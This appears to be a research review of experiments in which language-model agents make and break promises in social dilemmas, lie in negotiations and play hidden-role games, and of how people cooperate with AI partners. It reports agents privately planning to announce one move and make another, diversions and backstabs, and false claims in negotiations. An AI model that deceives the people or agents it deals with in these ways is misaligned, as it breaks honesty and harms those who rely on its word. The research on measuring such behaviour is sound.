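The "win-win" label can be too generous, though, because it is assigned as if the other players will keep their promises. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0, and a player who stays out gets 1 if someone else volunteers. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. Suppose two of three players have announced that they will volunteer. Either could gain a point by backing out and leave the group no worse off, so backing out counts as win-win for each of them. If both back out, as two copies of the same model might well do, all three players lose 5.

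### What a model that ignored its promises would score

Across all models, games and group sizes, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements. A model that ignored its own announcements would break an average of 66.7%. Because the experimenters worked through every possible announcement, this model's move would match its announcement only by chance, so it would break 50% of its announcements in the three games with two options and 83.3% in the three games with six.

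GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its announcements at every group size. In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B each broke about 83% of their announcements, the same rate as a player who always kept every token. The smaller Qwen3-30B broke none in that game and 29.4% overall. A model can therefore have a high rate in this experiment because it plays the most profitable move without considering its announcement.

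The models' written explanations partly fit this account. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. In 49.6% of them, the model never mentioned its announcement, and in another 4.3% it mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge departing from it. Just over half of the explanations therefore did not acknowledge breaking a promise. This share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano and exceeded half for only four of the nine models. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", so a model could have noticed the conflict and left it out.

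### Promises the experimenters wrote

The experimenters assigned these promises rather than letting the models make them, and the other players existed only as a line in the prompt. Nobody heard the promises or formed a false belief because of them, so none of the deviations meets Ward's definition of deception.

Shi and colleagues defend assigning the announcements on two grounds. It gives every model the same opportunities to gain by breaking a promise, whereas a model that announced only what it planned to do would have fewer. They also argue that a model that breaks promises assigned to it would probably break its own. The first argument is a good reason to use the design for comparing models, but the second is a guess. A person may feel little obligation to keep a promise that someone else made in their name, and a model that writes its own announcement can announce its best move and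 then make it.

Assigned announcements also make the explanations less trustworthy. In one fishing scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was assigned an announcement of 0 fish and caught 5. It explained that it had announced 0 to encourage the others to catch more. The researchers present this as an example of the highest level of strategic awareness, but Claude had not chosen the announcement, so it could not have had a motive for making it. It may have invented a deceptive plan to make sense of the prompt.

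### When agents write their own announcements

Largely the same team then let the agents make their own promises in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each of the six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others.

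How often the agents broke promises they had made themselves depended on the game. In groups of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in one game and 15.3% in another. Claude broke none in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so players gain by telling each other the truth about their effort.

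Opposite behaviour could also produce identical rates. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner nets 3 points if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. But switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more points and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so ordering the cheap dish is a dominated action.

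| | Usual announcement | Usual order | Broken announcements | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 promised restraint and didn't show it. The Llama agents announced that they would be greedy and then cooperated, which left everyone better off.

A fall in the rate doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them at first announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing expensive dishes. Their broken promises fell to zero and their trust in one another rose, but they kept ordering the same food and earning 2 points each.

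Broken promises did the most damage when one player relied on them. One Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order cheaply when the others announced they would. It earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent, and the gap lasted all ten rounds.

The private plans provide some evidence about intent. In the settings with the most broken promises, agents had planned over 90% of the breaks, writing privately that they would announce one move and make another. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the figure was only 4.5%, so most of those breaks look like changes of mind. However, the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that their rates do not estimate how often agents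 deceive in actual use.

### Threats that count as lies

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer game with more ways to mislead. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build up industry and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared natural resource. If the resource runs out, everyone loses. Agents can attack neighbours to take their industry, and each turn they can declare whom they will attack next, if anyone.

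The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did on the following turn. When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of the declarations did not match the agents' actions, compared with 65% when the prompt explicitly allowed lying. The first prompt did not forbid lying, so the 44% rate does not show whether agents would have obeyed a ban. The increase shows that a sentence in the prompt can substantially change how often agents do what they declare.

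Most of the mismatches were not betrayals. Bhandary and colleagues sort them into three types:

- In a *bluff*, the agent threatens an attack and doesn't carry it out.
- In a *diversion*, it names one target and attacks another. With permission to lie, diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations.
- In a *backstab*, it promises peace and then attacks. Backstabs made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

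An agent that doesn't carry out a threat may have been bluffing, or it may have reconsidered after the target built up its army. Comparing only the declaration and the later move can't distinguish these cases. In a game where the situation changes every turn, some moves wouldn't match the declarations even if every declaration were sincere.

Declarations also helped the group, even though so many were false. The resource ran out in 40% of runs without declarations and 7% of runs with them. However, the share of agents surviving to the end fell from 65% without declarations to 35% with them. The lie rate alone would have been a poor measure of whether letting the agents talk was worthwhile.

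### Games that require deceit

In the games described so far, an agent could always have told the truth. In a hidden-role game, however, a werewolf that announces its role has failed at its task. Success in such a game is evidence of the *ability* to deceive, but little evidence of the *inclination*, meaning how readily an agent deceives when honesty is an option. A model could also be inclined to deceive but bad at it, for example if it makes false promises that nobody believes.

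Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which crewmates complete tasks around a map while secret impostors kill them. Players discuss their suspicions at meetings and vote on whom to eject. Llama 3.2, a much weaker model than today's best, played every role. Another model, Gemini, classed 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, or vague language that misleads without being false, and only 2.2% as false statements, so a test that counted only false statements would have missed nearly all the deception.

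Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, though these games may also have had more meetings and more talk. No type of deception predicted who won. It is unclear how much of the equivocation was deceptive, because it was the most common label even for crewmates, who had no secret role to hide. An honest player who saw nothing useful may sound as vague as a guilty one.

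Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, which analyses 5,404 public remarks from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf played by 12 models. They compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and left out players with special roles, such as the seer, who can check one player's side each night. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but that difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their list of emotional words. A wolf who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" is questioning the evidence, with no obvious emotion.

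Three people also rated 392 of the remarks without knowing who had made them. They rated wolves higher for over-explaining in their own defence and presenting themselves as trustworthy, among other things. The raters agreed closely, but Cui and colleagues warn that nobody has validated these scales as measures of deception by language models. The researchers also did not check whether any remark was true. Players in either role can say true or false things, so the study describes how models talk in each role rather than how they talk when they lie.

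Differences in role can easily be mistaken for signs of deceit. A simple text classifier told wolves, including a special "wolf king", from villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but the same method told villagers with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, even though those players were all on the same side.

### Separate scores for producing and detecting deceit

In SocialGym's Werewolf games, the werewolves' wins partly reflected how weak the villagers were. When one model plays both sides, as in the Among Us experiment, the win rate can't separate skill at lying from skill at spotting lies. If a new version of the model improved equally at both, the win rate might not change.

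The abilities to deceive and to detect deceit don't always go together. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work in which reasoning models were better at producing deceit than at detecting it, while GPT-5-mini showed the reverse in SocialGym's game Resistance. Averaging the two scores would also combine a skill that protects an agent's owner with one that may put other people at risk.

A tester can measure how well models deceive by varying the speaker while keeping the listeners fixed, and how well they detect deception by giving every model the same recorded remarks. Cui and colleagues tested detection in five models by asking them whether single remarks came from wolves or villagers. The models were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real players hear whole conversations and see votes, so this test measures only part of the skill.

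A detection score needs to account for false accusations, because a judge that accuses everyone catches every wolf. Half of the remarks in this test came from wolves, but deceivers may be much rarer elsewhere. Suppose 10 of every 100 messages an agent receives are deceptive, and the agent correctly judges 70% of the deceptive messages and 70% of the honest ones. It will catch 7 of the 10 deceptive messages but also flag 27 of the 90 honest ones, so only about one in five of its accusations will be right.

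### From a rate to an intention

An agent can break half of its promises because it ignores them, changes its mind, cannot keep them or means to mislead. The rate of broken promises is the same in each case, but only meaning to mislead fits Ward's definition of deception, and only if someone believes the promise.

To attribute an intention to a system, a researcher also has to attribute beliefs to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a private plan is evidence of intent if it helps a tester correctly predict a broken promise, even if nobody knows what happened inside the model. The evidence is stronger if the prediction still holds after the tester changes the game.

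Ward's test suggests one such change. The tester could ask the agent to announce its order in two versions of the Diner's Dilemma, one where the other diners can still react and one where they have already ordered. An agent that promises to order cheaply only when the others can react is probably using the promise to influence them. If it makes the same promise in both versions, it may just be repeating what people usually say there. None of the experiments described here includes this comparison.

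A partner deciding whether to rely on an agent's next promise may not need to know why it broke earlier ones. In groups of its own copies, GPT-5.2's promises to order the cheap dish were worthless regardless of why it broke them. The reason matters more to a developer trying to fix the problem, because reminding the agent of its promise might help if it overlooked the promise but would do little if it planned to break it.

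## Whether people cooperate with language-model partners

Researchers mostly test agents with other agents because these tests are cheap to repeat whenever a new model comes out. An experiment with people needs a laboratory or a recruitment site, and enough money at stake that the players care about their choices.

Tests among agents may not predict much about how an agent will do with the public if people treat machines differently from other people. A model that always returns cooperation does well among models that do the same, but people may see it as an easy target. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers being more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver. This lower cooperation with machines is called the machine penalty, and researchers disagree about whether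 it persists when the machine can hold a conversation.

### Lower cooperation with ChatGPT

For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five one-shot games online. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the money. In the main comparison, the other player made two choices, one in case the person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. The players could not exchange messages and saw no results between games.

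| | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Entrust money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Pick the most popular of five planets, to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The gaps are modest, but they appear in all five games and come from 1,936 people who each made both choices. Asking for both choices together may have widened the gaps by prompting people to consider whether a machine deserves different treatment.

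Other participants knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT. They expected many partners to do so, and partners did hand over 41% of decisions. Yet these participants behaved much like people who knew they were dealing with a person. In this experiment, cooperation fell only when participants knew that a machine was deciding.

### Mistrust or exploitation

People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they feel free to take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma alone can't separate these explanations, since defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates or defects.

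The stag hunt can help separate mistrust of an AI partner from willingness to exploit it. In Dvorak and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 4. If only one player cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability $q$ expects $8q + (1-q)$ points from cooperating and $5q + 4(1-q)$ from defecting. Cooperating gives the higher expected score when $q$ is above one half, so someone who trusts the AI has no selfish reason to defect. The drop in cooperation from 76% with people to 70% with the AI therefore points to mistrust. Participants also rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people. They were wrong about the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because ChatGPT cooperated every time in both, and anyone who defected against it in the stag hunt lost 3 points by doing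 so.

Other experiments suggest that people exploit AI partners. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Deroy and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people cooperated less with an AI agent than with a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarises that work as showing that participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but felt less guilty about exploiting it.

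In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) asked participants what they expected their partner to do, to identify those who defected while expecting cooperation. In one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a person. When the game lasted several rounds, they cooperated less with the agent and exploited it more. The agent was acting on behalf of a human, as ChatGPT was for Dvorak and colleagues, so exploiting it hurt a person. A belief that cheating a machine hurts nobody therefore can't explain why people treated the agents worse in these two experiments, unless participants forgot or ignored the person behind the agent.

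### Repeated play with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talking changes this, in an experiment with 234 students at two British universities. They describe it as the first controlled experiment in which people converse freely with an AI partner in a repeated game with no fixed end. Each participant played seven matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a continuation probability of 0.8. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player 0. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35, well below the 0.8 used in the experiment.

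Three groups played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI chatbot. One group couldn't talk to it, one chatted with it for up to three minutes before each match, and one chatted with it for up to two minutes before every round. GPT-5.2 started each match with no memory of earlier ones. A fourth group played with other people and chatted with them for up to 40 seconds before every round. Participants received cash for their points in one randomly chosen match and took home £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee.

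| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Cooperation, first round of each match | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Cooperation, last three matches | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Rounds in which both players cooperated | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |

A single chat before the match raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of matches in every group, so the increase in first-round cooperation came from the people. In matches without chat, when cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases.

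With chat every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with other people. This difference is borderline significant, and in the last three matches it shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance. The gap in mutual cooperation is larger, at 14 points, but that is partly because GPT-5.2 itself cooperated often. The result is good evidence that people don't cooperate much less with machines under these conditions, but weak evidence that they prefer machines.

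### What the comparison leaves open

The claim that chat removes the penalty needs evidence of a penalty without chat, but Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing each other without chat. They cite an earlier experiment with the same payoff table in which people without chat cooperated 26% of the time, compared with 49% with GPT-5.2. This suggests there was no penalty, but the comparison isn't fair because the earlier game displayed the wrong move 10% of the time and paid players based on the displayed move, which makes cooperation riskier.

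The location of the sessions also complicates the results. The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the group with human partners played in Birmingham, so both main comparisons differ in laboratory as well as in the game. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two student populations similar. A difference between them is unlikely to explain a 35-point jump, but it could more plausibly explain some of the 8-point gap between human and AI partners.

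GPT-5.2 made a commitment in 99% of its chats before individual rounds, compared with 45% for people talking to each other, who typically contributed two words. People may have cooperated with the AI because of what it told them, even if they would have preferred a human partner who made the same promises. Crandall and colleagues' algorithm S# also needed messages to cooperate with people as well as people did with each other.

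### Estimating strategies from choices

Two people with the same cooperation rate may be following different rules. To find out which rules people used, Anwar and Georgalos applied a standard technique called the strategy frequency estimation method. It begins with a list of possible strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them but makes a mistake in any round with probability $\gamma$ (gamma). If strategy $k$ correctly predicts $m$ of a person's choices and gets $n$ wrong, the probability of those choices under that strategy is

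$$P_k = (1-\gamma)^m\,\gamma^n.$$

Suppose Ana and her partner play a five-round match. Her partner defects only in the second round, and Ana defects only in the third. With a mistake rate of 10%, the calculation is as follows.

| Strategy | Predicted choices | Wrong predictions | Probability of Ana's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C, C, D, C, C | 0 | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C | 1 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 |
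| Grim trigger | C, C, D, D, D | 2 | 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D | 4 | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 |

Ana's choices are nine times as probable under tit for tat as under unconditional cooperation. The method calculates how probable each person's choices are under each strategy, then searches for the mistake rate and the population share of each strategy that together make everyone's choices most probable. The next table gives the estimated shares. "Other" covers two strategies, one that punishes a defection for two rounds and one that repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

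| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The fall in tit for tat with the AI is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance, and more than half of the people who chatted with the AI every round still fit some conditional strategy.

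The method also can't easily distinguish strategies when nearly everyone cooperates. If neither Ana nor her partner had ever defected, tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would all have predicted her choices perfectly. These strategies can only be distinguished in rounds that follow a defection, which made up 16% of rounds in the group that chatted with the AI every round. Anwar and Georgalos had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, before the last sessions took place. They had concluded that conditional rules sustain cooperation with an AI and that people don't develop the trust in it that they have in each other. The cooperation rates are much more reliable than either explanation of the strategies behind them.

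### Whose threats were empty?

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats comes from 108 threats in the group that chatted with the AI every round, and it combines messages from people and GPT-5.2. People made threats in only about 14 of their 849 chats (1.6%), while GPT-5.2 did so in about 544 (64%). Even if people had carried out none of their threats, around 40 of the 54 threats that weren't carried out would have been GPT-5.2's.

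The finding is therefore mostly about the model. GPT-5.2 may have been bluffing, or it may have forgiven its partner after they talked again. Without chat, it was far less forgiving and nearly always punished a defection, usually until the match ended, as GPT-4 had in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

### Agents that sometimes break their word

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a person who cheated the AI had to face it again in the next round. Wang and colleagues removed that consequence by giving each player a new partner in every one of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their 1,152 participants were students at five Chinese universities. Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points, and mutual defection earned each 40. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player 10. Each player sent two messages before choosing.

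Some participants played with people and others with GPT-4 agents that had one of three personas. The *cooperative* agent was prompted to value both players' payoffs, the *selfish* agent to value only its own, and the *fair* agent to value both but put itself first. None of the prompts specified which move to make. Half of the participants knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the other half knew only that their partners could be either.

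People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, and the small difference was not statistically significant. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents and also with cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents kept every promise. The pattern was the same when participants didn't know what their partners were. In a test among agents, the cooperative persona would have the highest cooperation rate of the three, so that rate would be a poor guide to which agent people cooperate with most.

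The fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped because it resembles how people cooperate without letting others take advantage of them. They found that people cooperated most when agents broke promises at a low but non-zero rate.

The plot doesn't show that developers should make agents break promises, because it combines all three personas, which also differed in what they said and how they reasoned. To isolate the effect of broken promises, the experimenters would have needed to vary them at random in otherwise identical agents. The payoffs don't explain why broken promises would increase cooperation. Defecting gains a player 10 points against a partner who cooperates and 30 against one who defects, so an agent that occasionally defects gives a selfish partner more reason to defect. If the broken promises did help, they must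 have changed what people thought was fair or normal. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 at a high rate even though it rarely defected first, but it could retaliate in later rounds to show that it wouldn't let a partner exploit it.

A smaller machine penalty also remained despite the equal cooperation rates. People reached agreements to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other people, but they broke their promises to agents more often. After the game, participants guessed how many others in their position had cooperated. Among those who gave similar guesses, people with human partners cooperated as much as or more than people with fair agents. The agents seem to have made up for people's weaker sense of obligation to them by being better at securing agreements.

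An earlier experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), had a similar result without using language models of this kind. About 60–80% of participants cooperated when their partner proposed cooperation and kept to it, whether the partner was a human or an AI.

### What people expect from AI opponents

Expectations about other players matter even in games where nobody can be generous. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the range is 0 to 100 and the fraction is two thirds, random picks average about 50, which makes the target about 33. If everyone foresees this and picks 33, the target falls to 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to zero, the Nash equilibrium. A player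 who expects others to reason further should therefore choose a lower number.

The same people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Most of the change came from participants who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to be cooperative. Some players may have seen zero as a joint plan, since everyone ties if everyone picks it, but a purely competitive player would also choose zero against perfect reasoners. Choosing zero is a mistake if the models don't do the same. For example, if the others average 30, the target is about 20.

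Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, found that AI can affect play even when people make all the decisions. Their participants couldn't use AI, but some knew that other members of their group might consult it. This knowledge alone lowered contributions in a public goods game and effort in a weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

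Participants felt more distant from people who might use AI and expected them to contribute less. The proportion of participants who match what others give stayed about the same, so the drop in cooperation seems to come more from lower expectations than from less willingness to reciprocate. The weakest-link game supports this interpretation, because a player who expects high effort from everyone else gains nothing by making less effort.

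This appears to contradict Dvorak and colleagues, whose participants did not react to the possibility that ChatGPT was deciding. Unlike Atella-Suri and Kube's participants, theirs could also use ChatGPT when the roles were reversed. People may resent or distrust an advantage that only others have. Groups may also be more sensitive than pairs, since one uncooperative member can spoil the result for everyone.

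### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from whether cooperation was in the participants' own interest. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly behaved like tit for tat. Over an average match of five rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, a participant who always cooperated could expect 5 × 30 = 150 points, while one who always defected could expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. People therefore had reason to cooperate even without goodwill towards the machine, as long as they realised it would reciprocate. GPT-5.2 told them that it would, and in 98% of its chats before a match it stated a rule for how it would play. In Dvorak and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowered the participant's own score by 2 or 3 points, so people cooperated only if they were willing to give up points for the other side.

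On this account, talk works mainly by letting people know what the machine will do, and the machine penalty arises mostly because people are less willing to make sacrifices for a machine. The account fits those two experiments well but fits others less well. Wang and colleagues' participants gave up points to cooperate with fair agents they would never meet again, about as often as they did for people. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no penalty in one-shot games, where, on this account, it should be largest.

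Each of the other explanations also fails to account for some result:

- *Communication* can't be enough by itself, because the cooperative and selfish agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment talked fluently and still drew less cooperation than people did.
- *Repetition* removed any penalty in a game with an uncertain end and chat, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty only when the game was repeated. Their game had a fixed number of rounds, so the threat of future punishment was weaker.
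- *Disclosure* mattered for Dvorak and colleagues, whose participants cooperated less only when they knew the AI was deciding. It made little difference to the ranking of Wang and colleagues' agents.
- *Who receives the AI's earnings* is hard to assess. A human beneficiary didn't prevent the penalty in two experiments, while Anwar and Georgalos do not say whether anyone received GPT-5.2's points.

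Some departures from self-interest may have nothing to do with attitudes to machines. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer and told them that it followed grim trigger. Participants didn't have to guess their partner's strategy or care about its feelings, yet only 1–3% always played as rational choice theory predicts. Without human partners for comparison, researchers could easily mistake ordinary errors for hostility or kindness towards a machine.

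### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to vary the four conditions independently while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. Participants would play with a partner they believe to be a person or an AI, with or without chat, for one round or many, and with the partner's earnings going to a person or to nobody. This gives 16 groups. Rewarding participants for accurately predicting the partner's move would help distinguish mistrust from exploitation.

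The hardest part is keeping the partner's behaviour the same, because real people talk and play differently from models. *Experimental Exploration* (2025), by Jiang, Wang and Hui, avoided this problem by using language-model agents throughout and telling participants that they were playing with a human, a rule-based program or a language model. Cooperation varied with the description, but the experiment had only 30 participants, and many economics laboratories forbid lying to participants. Researchers could avoid deception by paying a person to send the same messages and follow the same strategy as the program. But participants would have to know about the arrangement, and might then see that person as little more than a machine.

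Early work on mixed groups suggests that cooperation may depend on what members do rather than on whether others see them as human or AI, as *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes.

The experiment would also need to be large. If each person makes one choice and about half of them cooperate, an experiment with 1,600 people, 100 in each of the 16 groups, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an overall penalty of 7 percentage points, the size that Dvorak and colleagues found in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Showing that chat removes a penalty of that size would take about four times as many people, because the experimenter would have to estimate the penalty separately with and without chat and then compare the two. Having each person make several choices would reduce the number needed, but 54 people per group, as in most of Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, is far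 too few.

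## Negotiation and Diplomacy against people

In most of those experiments, a person and a machine each chose between two actions. Negotiators, by contrast, have to learn what the other side wants, think of terms that suit both, and argue for a good share of the gains, usually while hiding the worst deal they would accept. A cooperation rate can't distinguish a negotiator who is good at finding profitable deals but bad at keeping much of the profit from one with the opposite strengths.

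### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose Ben is offering Ana a job, and they have to agree on her start date, from 1 July to 1 September, and how many days a week she can work from home, from zero to four. Ana gets up to 40 points for a late start and up to 80 for working from home. Ben gets up to 80 points for an early start and up to 40 for having her in the office. Points change evenly between the extremes. If the talks fail, each has an alternative worth 30 points.

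| Deal | Ana's points | Ben's points | Gain over alternatives (Ana, Ben) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues: 1 August, two days at home | 60 | 60 | 30, 30 | 60 |
| Trade: 1 July, four days at home | 80 | 80 | 50, 50 | 100 |
| Ana pushes harder: mid-July, four days at home | 90 | 60 | 60, 30 | 90 |

Splitting each issue down the middle looks fair, but both do better if each gives way on the issue they care less about.

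If a deal is worth $u_i$ to player $i$ and that player's best alternative is worth $b_i$, the player's surplus is $s_i = u_i - b_i$. The joint surplus, or "total pie", and each player's share of it are

$$P = s_1 + s_2, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{P}.$$

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The first deal is not Pareto efficient, but the other two are, even though the third has fewer total points than the second. A player's share of the total is also a poor measure by itself, because two thirds of 60 points is 40, which is less than half of 100 points.

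### How PieArena ranks negotiators

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts exercises from MBA negotiation courses, including job offers, a property sale and a licensing deal. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. Each knows only its own priorities and what it will fall back on if there is no deal. A program converts the final terms into points.

To choose the models, the researchers first tested 232 on a sale that could not satisfy both sides' requirements. Only 149 walked away in all six attempts. After further tests and the addition of some newer models, the final set had 13.

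The ranking uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that predicts shares of the pie instead of wins. The expected share of model $i$ against model $j$ is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma x + \phi)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a model's skill, $\gamma$ is the advantage of speaking first, $x$ is 1 if model $i$ speaks first and −1 if it doesn't, and $\phi$ is the advantage of its role. With no other advantages, a skill lead of 0.4 predicts a 60% share. The method ranks models only on claiming value, since half of a small pie counts the same as half of a large one.

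Zhu and colleagues test value creation separately by having copies of a model negotiate six issues in a consulting job with each other. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students achieved an average of 87.4% of the maximum joint value. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and six models did significantly worse.

### What the scaffolding did

The researchers then added a scaffold of two prompts that run before each message. The first has the model record every offer and infer what the other side values, and the second has it plan its next move. In one job negotiation, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus and later cut it to $25,000. The record noted the cut, and the candidate's next message asked for the $40,000.

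With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scaffolding helps weaker models most and adds little for the strongest. But these averages leave out negotiations that ended without a valid deal, which create no surplus under the benchmark's rules. The last column below counts those failures as zero.

| Without → with scaffolding | Share of largest pie, completed deals | Completed deals, out of 20 | Share of largest pie, all 20 |
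|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% → 97% | 19 → 19 | 91% → 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% → 90% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
| Grok 3 | 85% → 96% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 86% | 20 → 12 | 75% → 52% |

Claude's improvement holds up. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got better terms but completed fewer deals, and they did worse overall.

In negotiations between different models, scaffolding raised ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth to seventh place in scenarios with several issues. Claude Opus 4.5's share in those scenarios fell from 59% to 51%. Its opponents also had scaffolding, and one side's share can rise only if the other's falls, so the drop doesn't mean scaffolding made Claude worse.

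### GPT-5 against business students

Students also negotiated with GPT-5 in two exercises. In the property sale, where price was the only issue, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus across 68 completed deals. Its share was 58% without scaffolding and 62% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 was always the buyer and no students played each other in this exercise, so some of its lead may have come from being the buyer.

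The second exercise, a job offer with seven issues, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the roles. The students had just learned how to trade concessions across issues, and GPT-5 had scaffolding. In 40 completed deals, the students took 54% of the pie, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%. Neither side clearly did better, but the sample is too small to show that they were equally good. Students playing the recruiter earned about 33,700 points, and those playing the candidate earned about 23,100. This gap was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests how much a role might matter in the property sale.

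GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the comparison probably understates what the best models can now do against the same students.

### What the deals hide

Zhu and colleagues also recorded how the models behaved when they negotiated with each other. A language model read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and counted false factual claims. The table gives results without scaffolding.

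| | Average share of the pie | Lies per 100 messages | Calculated own points correctly | Followed the required output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 23 | 99.6% | 99% |
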